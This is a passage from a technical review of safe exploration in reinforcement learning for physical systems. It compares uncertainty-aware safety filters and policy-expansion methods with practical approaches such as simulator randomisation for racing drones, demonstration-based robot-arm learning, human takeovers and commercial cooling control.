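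The proof first bounds the chance of failure in a single step. With the 0-or-1 cost, if the expected $V$ of the next state is at most 0.05, the chance that $V$ reaches 1 is at most 5%. Over 100 steps, this bound alone would allow near-certain failure. The proof therefore also requires the backup policy to lower the expected cost at each step, so that the system tends to move away from danger. The paper shows how to calculate δ from the speed of this decrease, but gives no value of δ for its experiments.

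The guarantee also requires the plausible set to contain the true dynamics, so δ has to account for both possible failures. If the noise causes a failure with probability 1% and the plausible set is wrong with probability 5%, δ is just under 6%. More evidence about the noise would not bring it below 5%. Training also has to find a backup policy that works, and for some systems none exists.

Curi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks, with 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. In the first, an aircraft's pitch angle started at −0.2 radians and had to stay at or below zero. H-UCSF was the only one of four methods with no violations, and its return was comparable to the others'. In the second, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah had to keep its average speed below a limit. H-UCSF and Safe-CEM, another model-based method, both avoided violations, and H-UCSF had the higher return.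 The aircraft task is the better test of the learned backup policy, because the runner, unlike the aircraft, can stop by doing nothing and so hardly needs a backup.

For the first ten episodes of each task, the agent acted at random to collect data for its model. This happened to be safe from the chosen starting positions, but nobody could assume it would be safe on a real aircraft.

### Enlarging the safe region

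H-UCSF takes the set of plausible models as given. Curi says it is unclear where this set should come from, and points out that if it is too large, the filter may be unable to guarantee safety. The agent needs data to shrink the set, but it can't collect that data safely until the set is small enough.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, escape this circle by starting with at least one policy that is known to stay within the budget. Their algorithm then works outwards:

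1. For each safe policy π′, the agent calculates $P(\pi')$, the highest expected cost under any plausible model.
2. It adds a new policy π to the safe set if $P(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$, where $D$ is an upper limit on the extra cost of acting like π instead of π′.
3. From the enlarged set, it runs the policy that passes through the most uncertain states.
4. It updates the model, which lowers the pessimistic costs, and repeats the process.

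After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and chooses the safe policy with the highest return.

If the budget is 10 and a policy has a pessimistic cost of 7, the agent can add policies whose extra cost is at most 3. If new data lower the pessimistic cost to 4, the agent can add policies whose extra cost is at most 6. It can therefore reach policies it could not certify at the start.

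The agent explores where it is uncertain because seeking reward may not enlarge the safe set. A car rewarded for quick trips gets no reward for practising hard stops on an empty road, but those stops might provide the data needed to show that a higher speed is safe, which would make its trips quicker.

In theory, the steps outwards can be very small, because $D$ grows with the square of the episode length. For an episode of 100 steps, with a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and dynamics that change no faster than the action does, an allowance of 3 would let each action change by only about 0.00003. Vignola and colleagues note that practical versions of such methods replace the worst-case search with heuristics and so lose the original guarantee.

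ActSafe may also perform poorly at its task while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which avoids a separate exploration phase. It starts from a cautious *prior policy*, which may come from a simulator or old data. At each step, the agent adds the cost already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, and compares the total with its budget. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, it takes the action if the estimate is 5 but follows the prior policy if the estimate is 7.

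Inside the learned model, a simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would collect from then on. The agent thus learns to avoid triggering the prior policy whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to find better policies and enlarge the safe set. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the expected-cost budget and the average regret falls towards zero.

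Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, samples many possible versions of the dynamics and requires a policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget under each one. It also requires each episode to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, instead of using a bonus. If the policy with the highest predicted return already meets this minimum, the requirement has no effect. On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

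SOOPER and SBSRL have both worked on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind tyres. SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled its reward, while the average cost stayed within budget throughout training in an experiment with five random seeds. SBSRL started from recorded drives and, in an experiment with three seeds, also improved on its first policy while staying within budget. A version of SBSRL that checked the constraint only against the average estimate had higher costs, so the uncertainty estimate made learning safer on this car.

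These results concern whether agents stayed within a budget, which may still allow collisions. In the SBSRL experiment, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost by hitting the obstacle, so a light bump could be acceptable. In most of their simulations, Wendl and colleagues estimated the cost by averaging 128 runs. The average shows whether a policy met its budget, but the worst run may have had a much higher cost.

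### No safe start, or no safe path

Without any prior knowledge, no method can guarantee that its first action is safe. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed in that case, because the dynamics could be such that every policy fails. Every method here therefore relies on an outside source, such as a simulator, recorded data or a person, to start safely.

That source may have drawbacks. If a person crashed the car while recording the first dataset, those crashes aren't counted among the agent's failures. A policy from a simulator is a safe start only if the designer knows how much the simulator can differ from reality. If the designer overestimates this difference, there may be no policy that looks safe, and if they underestimate it, the agent may start with an unsafe one.

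Even with a safe start, the agent may find no series of safe policies that leads to the best one. More data can help if the policies in between are safe but the agent rules them out because they fall within its safety margin. As it learns more, it can reduce the margin, which may connect two separate safe regions. But if the policies in between really are dangerous, like the speeds at which a learner wobbles on a bicycle, more data won't give the agent a safe route through them.

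In the second case, the designer has to change the problem. The agent could practise the dangerous part in a simulator, or on a test track where failures do little damage. The designer could also supply another safe policy on the far side of the gap, for example by recording an expert. The agent could then explore outwards from both policies.

### Filters that learn from failures and uncertainty

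ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL choose whole policies or keep a running total of costs. Other recent methods return to using a filter, but give up some or all of the formal guarantee to handle more complex systems.

Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, trains a filter that avoids both failures and states where the model is uncertain. Curi's filter considers the worst that could happen in an uncertain state, whereas this one treats entering such a state as a failure. The training repeats a cycle:

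1. The agent fits a model to all its data.
2. It trains the filter in simulated runs until the filter passes a test.
3. It trains the ordinary policy with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly on the real system.
4. It adds the new data, so the region where the model is certain grows and the next filter can be less strict.

At each step, the filter separates allowed actions from forbidden ones. For example, if a single control runs from −1 (full acceleration) to 1 (full braking), a strict setting of 0.9 allows only values of at least 0.8, while a loose setting of 0.1 in the same direction allows values of at least −0.8. In training, the filter receives a reward for every step the simulated system stays safe and certain, minus a penalty for strictness, because without the penalty it might forbid nearly everything.

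Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart and pole and a simulated two-legged walker. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe methods and performed at least as well. The designer only has to define failure and provide some initial data. However, Frauenknecht and colleagues say the method gives no rigorous guarantee, because it learns its filter from a limited number of simulated runs. Its safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate in the region it treats as certain.

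Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe UPSi, a filter that plans ahead each time the agent proposes an action. It uses an ensemble to calculate *reachable sets*, the states the system might enter, and accepts the action only if it can find a plan that respects the constraints and stays where the model's uncertainty is low. The calculation of these sets is rigorous, but the version that substantially reduced failures in training was simplified, so a guarantee for the full method doesn't automatically apply to it.

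Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a filter called *SEVI* on a real robot arm as it learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. SEVI uses a neural network to estimate the risk of a future violation, and how much evidence supports that estimate, without predicting the dynamics. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a *recovery policy* takes over and moves the arm somewhere safer.

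Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions on the robot. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policy.

| Method on the real robot | Unsafe events | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, with no safety filter | 56 | 71% |
| SQRL-style filter, risk only | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

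The two versions of SEVI differ only in whether the robot also hands over control when the risk estimate is uncertain. Adding this handover halved the number of unsafe events and improved the final policy. This is some of the clearest hardware evidence that accounting for uncertainty can help prevent failures, though the uncertainty is about risk rather than the dynamics. In simulation, SEVI had a smaller advantage over the SQRL-style filter, with 30% fewer unsafe events when removing a block from a stack and 13% fewer when carrying a nut to a peg.

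Still, 15 events in three hours is one every 12 minutes. The count also leaves out the examples of failure that SEVI needs in advance. For each task, Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs just to set the thresholds. This may be acceptable for a robot that handles connectors, but not for a car that would need 50 real collisions before it could drive in traffic.

The next table compares the seven methods. The guarantees assume ideal versions of the algorithms, and the test results come from practical ones.

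| Method | Guarantee during learning | What it needs first | Most demanding test described | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-UCSF | High probability of no violation in a run | A correct plausible set and a working backup policy | Simulated aircraft and two-legged runner | None |
| ActSafe | Expected cost within budget in every episode | A safe policy and a calibrated model | Simulated control from camera images | Significantly fewer violations than other methods |
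| SOOPER | Expected cost within budget in every episode | A safe prior policy and a calibrated model | Real race car | Average cost within budget |
| SBSRL | Expected cost within budget in every episode | A safe policy and a known limit on the prior model's error | Real race car | Cost within budget |
| Dyna-SAuR | None that is rigorous | A definition of failure and initial data | Simulated two-legged walker | At least 100 times fewer than other safe methods |
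| UPSi | Rigorous reachable sets in the full version | An ensemble that is accurate where it is certain | Training with a simplified version | Substantially fewer |
| SEVI | None | Examples of success, failure and recovery | Real robot arm | 15 per session, against 56 without a filter |

The failure counts aren't comparable between rows, because the tasks and the definitions of failure differ. Reducing failures a hundredfold on a simulated walker may be easier than halving them on a robot arm that works from camera images.

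### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The formal guarantees for H-UCSF, ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all assume that the true dynamics lie within the agent's stated uncertainty. Neural networks often violate this assumption, as Singh's audit of a walking robot's model showed. Suppose the car with more data were as overconfident as that model was in its one-step predictions, so that its disagreement should be 6.6 times larger. The car's model puts the chance of needing more than 45 m to stop at about 0.03%, so the filter allows the late stop, but the correct figure would be about 26%. If the car overshoots because its model is wrong, it will probably keep overshooting until new data correct the model.

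Uncertainty estimates can also become inaccurate when they are extended from one step to a whole run. Polymenakos (2020), in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, developed an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes to predict the risk of a policy before trying it. In one experiment, two simulated cars approached a junction, and the algorithm blocked any policy with a predicted chance of safety below 90%. That threshold is quite loose. If every policy only just met it, the chance of at least one collision in 15 trials would be 79%.

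To predict several steps ahead, such methods commonly use *moment matching*, which replaces the true spread of possible states with a bell curve after every step. Polymenakos gives an example of a system that settles at zero only if it starts close enough to zero. As the starting position becomes more uncertain, more runs fail to settle, but moment matching doesn't account for them. Polymenakos derives a wider bound that accounts for these runs but requires more computation. The method still relies on the Gaussian process's own variance and doesn't limit the model's error.

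The theory can also require far more computation than is feasible. SBSRL's proof requires enough sampled models that at least one is close to the true system everywhere. For a system with ten state components, a moderate limit on the prior model's error ($B=2$) and 95% confidence, that means at least 1.4 billion models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice. Their race car used an ensemble of neural networks instead, so its good record is experimental evidence and doesn't follow from the theorem.

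The results for SEVI and SBSRL suggest that an imperfect estimate can still prevent many failures. But the estimate may be less useful in unfamiliar conditions, when the agent most needs it. In the USB task, SEVI's network missed 18% of unsafe runs under familiar conditions and 43% after Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables.

A record without failures is also limited evidence of safety. If an agent completes 90 filtered episodes without a violation, as in one run of H-UCSF, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per episode, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the agent would need to complete about 3,000 episodes without a failure while keeping the same policy.

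## What do agents trained for real systems rely on in practice?

Some of the most successful learned controllers on real machines don't estimate how uncertain their dynamics are, and some have no dynamics model at all. Their designers relied on simulators, demonstrations, human supervisors and controllers that already worked. These systems challenge Curi's thesis that an agent has to plan with its epistemic uncertainty, but they may also support it if people had to supply by hand the knowledge that an uncertainty estimate would have provided.

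### Moving the crashes into simulation

Racing drones usually learn in a simulator with domain randomisation. The designer first measures the machine to get a nominal value $\theta_i^0$ for each physical parameter, such as its thrust or drag. At the start of every simulated episode, the program draws new values from a range around the nominal ones:

$$\theta_i\sim\text{Uniform}\big((1-p)\,\theta_i^0,\ (1+p)\,\theta_i^0\big).$$

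With $p=0.1$, the simulated thrust can be up to 10% weaker or stronger than the measured one. The policy usually doesn't receive the simulated values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. If the range is wide enough, it also covers the real machine. Nearly all the trial and error happens in the simulator, so limited data and crashes during learning matter much less. The policy still has to be robust to the differences between the simulator and the machine.

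Training in simulation maximises the average return over randomly drawn simulator settings. Greedy planning similarly maximises the average return over plausible models, and it explored too little in Curi's experiments. Averaging does less harm in simulated training because the agent can try anything there without using the real machine. But people choose the ranges for the simulator settings, and simulated training can't show whether those ranges include the real machine.

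Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured how much randomisation a racing drone needs. They estimated a small drone's parameters from flights by a human pilot, then trained policies with different randomisation ranges. Each policy trained for 100 million simulated steps, or about eleven and a half days of flying, and then made three real 12-second flights around a figure-eight track. The table shows average rewards. The policy in the last row was trained with ranges that covered both this drone and a larger one.

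| Randomisation | Reward in simulation | Reward in real flight | Gates passed in each real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 37 |
| Ranges for two drones | 70 | 49 | 31 |

The policy trained without randomisation scored highest in simulation but failed on the real drone, even though the simulator's parameters came from real flights. Randomising the parameters by 10% was enough to fix this, and wider ranges made the drone slower. The policy trained for two drones flew both of them. In simulation, the policies trained only for the small drone crashed almost every time on the larger one, even with 30% randomisation, because the two drones' parameter ranges didn't overlap.

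Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the network its recent states and actions, or the drone's true parameters, so that it could adapt to the drone it was flying. None of these inputs clearly helped, which surprised them. They suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result.

### A drone that beat human champions

Swift was the first autonomous drone system to beat champion pilots, winning several races against each of three champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). It combined training in simulation with data from the physical world. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, reaching about 100 km/h. It used one camera and onboard motion sensors, without any external tracking equipment.

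The team fitted the simulator to recordings of fast flights, but didn't report how many. They also removed the drone's propellers and threw it spinning through the air to measure how its rotations affect one another. For most policies, they then randomised nearly every parameter by 40–50%. The final policy was a small neural network that sent commands to the motors 500 times a second.

In the knockout races, the drone completed two laps in 16.6 to 17.2 seconds, while the fastest listed human time was 19.1 seconds. The race results are less clear than this speed advantage, because none of the drone's three opponents finished their heats against it and the drone has no finishing time in the final.

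During the drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the nominal model by more than 30%, but it stayed under control. Faster policies were generally less reliable. The slowest policy finished 88% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial finished five out of seven (71%).

Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones poorly. The simulator didn't include errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, and these caused some of the real crashes. In one case, the accelerometer reached its limit during hard turns and gave wildly wrong readings. To correct for this, the team compared each reading with the acceleration that the drone's physical model predicted. If they differed too much, the drone used the prediction and treated its position estimate as less certain, so that it relied more on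 the camera. All three later flights with this correction succeeded, compared with two out of four without it.

MonoRace therefore tracked uncertainty only about where the drone was, and had no estimate of how wrong its dynamics model might be. It also had no protection against situations that the designers left out of training. In a race with other drones, it flew into one because it had no way to detect them. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies for races with several drones. Its simulator varies mass by 5% and thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, and adds delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Its policies also work on real drones without further training.

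Training in simulation avoided most of the crashes that learning would have caused. The team could tolerate the rest because the drone weighs less than a kilogram, but the same approach would be unacceptable for an aircraft with passengers. After a crash or repair, the team flew the drone around the track with one of its more cautious policies and used the images to recalibrate the camera.

### Learning on the robot with demonstrations

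A simulator is less useful when a robot has to push a connector into a tight socket or bend a cable, because contact and soft materials are hard to model. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, trained a robot arm on such tasks directly. Their software uses a model-free algorithm. Training works as follows:

1. A person steers the arm through 20 successful attempts.
2. The designers provide a way to recognise success, usually a classifier trained on camera images.
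3. The robot practises. Every update to its policy takes half its data from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts.
4. The algorithm makes many updates for each step the robot takes, to learn as much as possible from limited data.

To keep a bad action from breaking anything, the designers limited how hard the arm can push. The policy chooses a target position ten times a second, and a low-level controller pulls the arm towards it like a damped spring, 1,000 times a second. A distant target would produce a large force, so the controller treats the target as at most a distance Δ away. The force from the spring and damper is then at most

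$$k_p\Delta+2k_d\Delta f,$$

where $k_p$ is the stiffness, $k_d$ is the damping and $f$ is the controller's frequency. The limit holds even if the policy acts at random, so it doesn't depend on an accurate prediction. But it covers only how hard the arm pushes. Shithil and Liu still saw many unsafe events when they tested SERL without a safety filter.

The robot took 20 minutes to learn to insert a circuit-board component and 31 to learn to route a cable. Learning to move an object between bins, and to put it back, took 105 minutes. Each finished policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Policies that only imitated people, even with 100 demonstrations, succeeded a tenth as often at inserting the component and a fifth as often at routing the cable. Researchers at another university took 19 minutes to train their own robot to insert a peg, and it also succeeded in all 100 attempts.

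### Letting a person take over

For harder tasks, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added human corrections. In its system, HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations, so the policy keeps learning from them. The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves.

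Most tasks, including inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan, took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the robot succeeded in every test. Fitting a timing belt with two arms took six hours. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data succeeded in 2% of attempts at the timing belt and about 50% on average across the tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues also tested the full shelf assembly, which the robot completed in all ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

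Too much human intervention can mislead the agent. If a person repeatedly takes over for a long time and finishes the task, the agent learns to overestimate the value of the states in which it needed help. Some tasks are also too fast for a person to correct. One robot learned to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and its training used 30 demonstrations and no interventions.

Some of the robustness comes from how the designers set up the task. They started the arm from random positions and measured its movements relative to the starting point, so the policy could still succeed if the socket moved. However, *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) points out that systems of this kind don't explicitly address changes in what the camera sees.

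Researchers are now trying to reduce how much human help training needs. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces AutoSERL, which uses one demonstration and intervenes automatically. AutoSERL needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) aims to make better use of human corrections, but its training still starts with 20 demonstrations per task. *Semantics-to-Contact* also describes a method that uses uncertainty about the robot's policy to bring in human help, without needing a model of the dynamics.

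### Further training for pretrained robot policies

A robot can also start from a policy that has already learned many tasks, such as a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The model may handle a new task fairly well but not reliably enough for daily use, so researchers improve it with reinforcement learning on the robot.

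*π\*0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, and people correct it when necessary. The system then estimates the *advantage* of each action from this experience, meaning how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do. It trains the model with these estimates as an extra input, so that the model can learn from good and bad attempts and still favour the better actions.

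The resulting model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso with a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot's final reliability therefore depends on how often it failed before.

Large models are also slow, which is a problem when a robot must react quickly, for example to a falling object. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) accounts for this delay during training. It combines a large pretrained policy with a small one that edits its actions, and tests the combination on real robots in tasks that need fast reactions. *RL Token* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, is another method for starting online learning from a pretrained model.

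These methods make data efficiency harder to measure, because a count of attempts at the new task leaves out all the robot data used to pretrain the model. The same is true, to a smaller degree, of SERL, whose vision network was pretrained on a large collection of photographs. A company that already has such a model may reasonably ignore the pretraining data, but a comparison with an agent trained from scratch should include it.

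### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling plants already have working controllers and years of logs, but operators can't let an agent experiment freely. According to *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023), data centres have kept their rule-based controllers because the rules have a long record of keeping temperatures within range, while a bad learned policy could overheat the equipment and interrupt services. The risk is highest when an agent first starts to explore. The paper therefore uses the existing rules as a starting point and requires acceptable cooling at every moment of every episode.

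The best-documented test outside data centres took place in two commercial facilities, where DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one facility and 13% at the other. The team had to train the controller on old logs, keep it within constraints and find a fair way to evaluate it. These difficulties also appear in the 2019 list of nine challenges; Mankowitz co-wrote both papers.

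*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the system had two kinds of constraints. The controller can easily guarantee limits on actions, such as a permitted range for a setting, by never choosing a forbidden value. Meeting limits on future sensor readings, such as a maximum temperature, depends on a prediction that may be wrong. An estimate of uncertainty could help most with the second kind, but the energy savings don't show how much any such estimate contributed.

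The system learned to predict the total result over a fixed period after each action, whereas many algorithms base each estimate on their own estimates of later states. The team found the simpler approach easier for facility managers to reason about, which matters when they decide whether to keep the controller on. The survey cautions that these were two live experiments, not a lasting rollout.

Sources disagree on what counts as reinforcement learning. The survey doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case without a public primary source that shows more than predictive control. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for a large commercial data centre that explored within safe limits, learned a simple linear model and replanned at every step to correct for errors. By Curi's definition, this is model-based reinforcement learning. Frequent replanning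 is another way to handle model errors without estimating their size.

Limits set by people also seem to work better than penalties alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitated existing behaviour and then corrected unsafe actions before carrying them out. It broke temperature limits much less often than a method that only penalised violations in the reward, and it still saved substantial power.

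The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Real data | Protection from failure | Source of robustness | Treatment of unknown dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoRace | Recorded flights to fit the simulator | Training in simulation; cheap crashes | Wide random ranges | People chose the ranges |
| SERL | 20 demonstrations and 20–105 minutes of training | Limit on contact force | Random starts and relative positions | No dynamics model |
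| HIL-SERL | 20–30 demonstrations and 1–6 hours of training | Force limit on contact tasks; human takeovers | As SERL, plus human corrections | No dynamics model |
| *π\*0.6* | Robot attempts and corrections, after pretraining | Human corrections | Broad pretraining and practice in real settings | Estimates of how good actions are |
| Commercial cooling | Old logs and live tests at two sites | Limits on actions and predicted readings | Little evidence beyond the two sites | Predictions learned from logs |

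### Learned policies against simple rules

When an operator already has working rules, a learned policy has to beat them to be worth adopting. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) compared standard model-free reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, DQN, Q-learning and SARSA, with rule-based controllers on simulated versions of practical problems.

| Simulated task | Algorithm | Some of the rules it competed with | Result |
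|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing water from a dam | PPO | Fixed releases; an average of past demand | Higher return and far fewer overflows |
| Running a lift | Q-learning, SARSA | Longest or shortest queue first | Shorter waits |
| Managing a microgrid's battery | PPO | Use the battery first; use only the market | Higher profit, but large swings |
| Running pumps in a water network | DQN | The network's default rules | More reliable supply |
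| Trading euros against dollars | PPO, DQN | Buy and hold; sell and hold | No consistent advantage, but steadier daily results |

PPO also beat a fixed action at picking up small objects with a robot arm. So standard algorithms can compete with simple rules on several quite different problems without special treatment of uncertainty.

However, some of the rules were weak baselines. No dam operator would release the same amount of water every day, and the comparison didn't include the human decisions in the dam's historical records. The water network's default rules were a more realistic test. All the agents also learned in simulators, where mistakes did no damage, so the results don't show whether the same algorithms could learn safely or quickly on a real dam. Salaorni and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee good performance in deployment.

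### Is uncertainty unnecessary, or do people supply what it would provide?

SERL learned difficult contact tasks in less than half an hour of real training without a dynamics model, which makes it a strong counterexample to the claim that an agent must plan with epistemic uncertainty. Luo, Hu and colleagues argue that a lack of careful implementation holds back reinforcement learning on robots more than a lack of better algorithms. MonoRace similarly suggests that robustness doesn't require calculating a set of plausible models, since its drone flew without anyone doing so first.

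People gave each system much of its knowledge about what might happen. The ranges from which MonoRace drew random values served as a plausible set, and in the experiment by Ferede and colleagues, the real drone couldn't fly the track without such ranges. SERL's demonstrations made much of the exploration unnecessary. A robot with 20 successful demonstrations has examples of success from its first update, whereas agents without optimism often never found the reward on the pendulum with penalised movements. In HIL-SERL, the human operator acted as both the safety filter and the backup policy.

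Human knowledge is a good explanation of why these systems succeeded, but it doesn't show that the *agent* has to estimate its uncertainty. Every successful system contains some human knowledge, so the same explanation could be used to dismiss any counterexample. A better test is to keep the human help the same and add an uncertainty estimate, as in the experiments with Shithil and Liu's robot arm and Vignola and colleagues' race car. In both, the estimate made learning safer, even though the robots already had demonstrations or recorded drives.

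Another way to test what agents rely on is to remove human help. The Mini Wheelbot learned to race without an engineered simulator, which suggests that an uncertainty-aware model can replace one. AutoSERL also removed most of the human help and performed roughly as well as HIL-SERL, so there may be several ways to do without that help.

The choice between randomizing a simulator and learning a probabilistic model may depend on which takes less work. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that building an accurate, fast simulator takes a lot of engineering, and that finding the right randomization ranges is tedious. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the machine, and if they are too wide, it becomes overly cautious. A learned probabilistic model provides some variation automatically because it includes the noise in the real data. Adjusting the ranges by hand is probably easier for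 a drone with well-understood physics, but learning the dynamics may be the only practical option for a wheel that slips in ways nobody can model accurately.

### Tasks without these aids

Many tasks lack one of these aids but have another. A robot that handles cables has no accurate simulator, but people can show it what to do. A building's cooling system can return to its old controller if the new one performs badly, but its logs mostly record the old controller's actions and may contain few better ones.

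Demonstrations are harder to get when people can't do the task themselves. Nobody can balance a unicycle robot by choosing its motor torques many times a second, so the Mini Wheelbot's human driver could steer it only through a controller that already kept it upright. The designer of a robot without such a controller would need another source of safe data.

Other tasks have no safe fallback when the agent needs one. A robot arm can usually stop, but a car that has started to skid can't return to a safe state just by handing control to another policy. A person may also be too slow to help. Designers can prepare for these situations in simulation or on a test track, but only if they think of them in advance.

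Systems that interact with people have some of the most serious gaps. The health apps and tutoring programs that Gazi and colleagues discuss have few interactions with each user, and usually no accurate simulator of their users to make up for that. An agent prescribing a new combination of drugs could lack all three aids: an accurate simulator of the patient, a record of doctors using the drugs well, and a way to undo a harmful dose.
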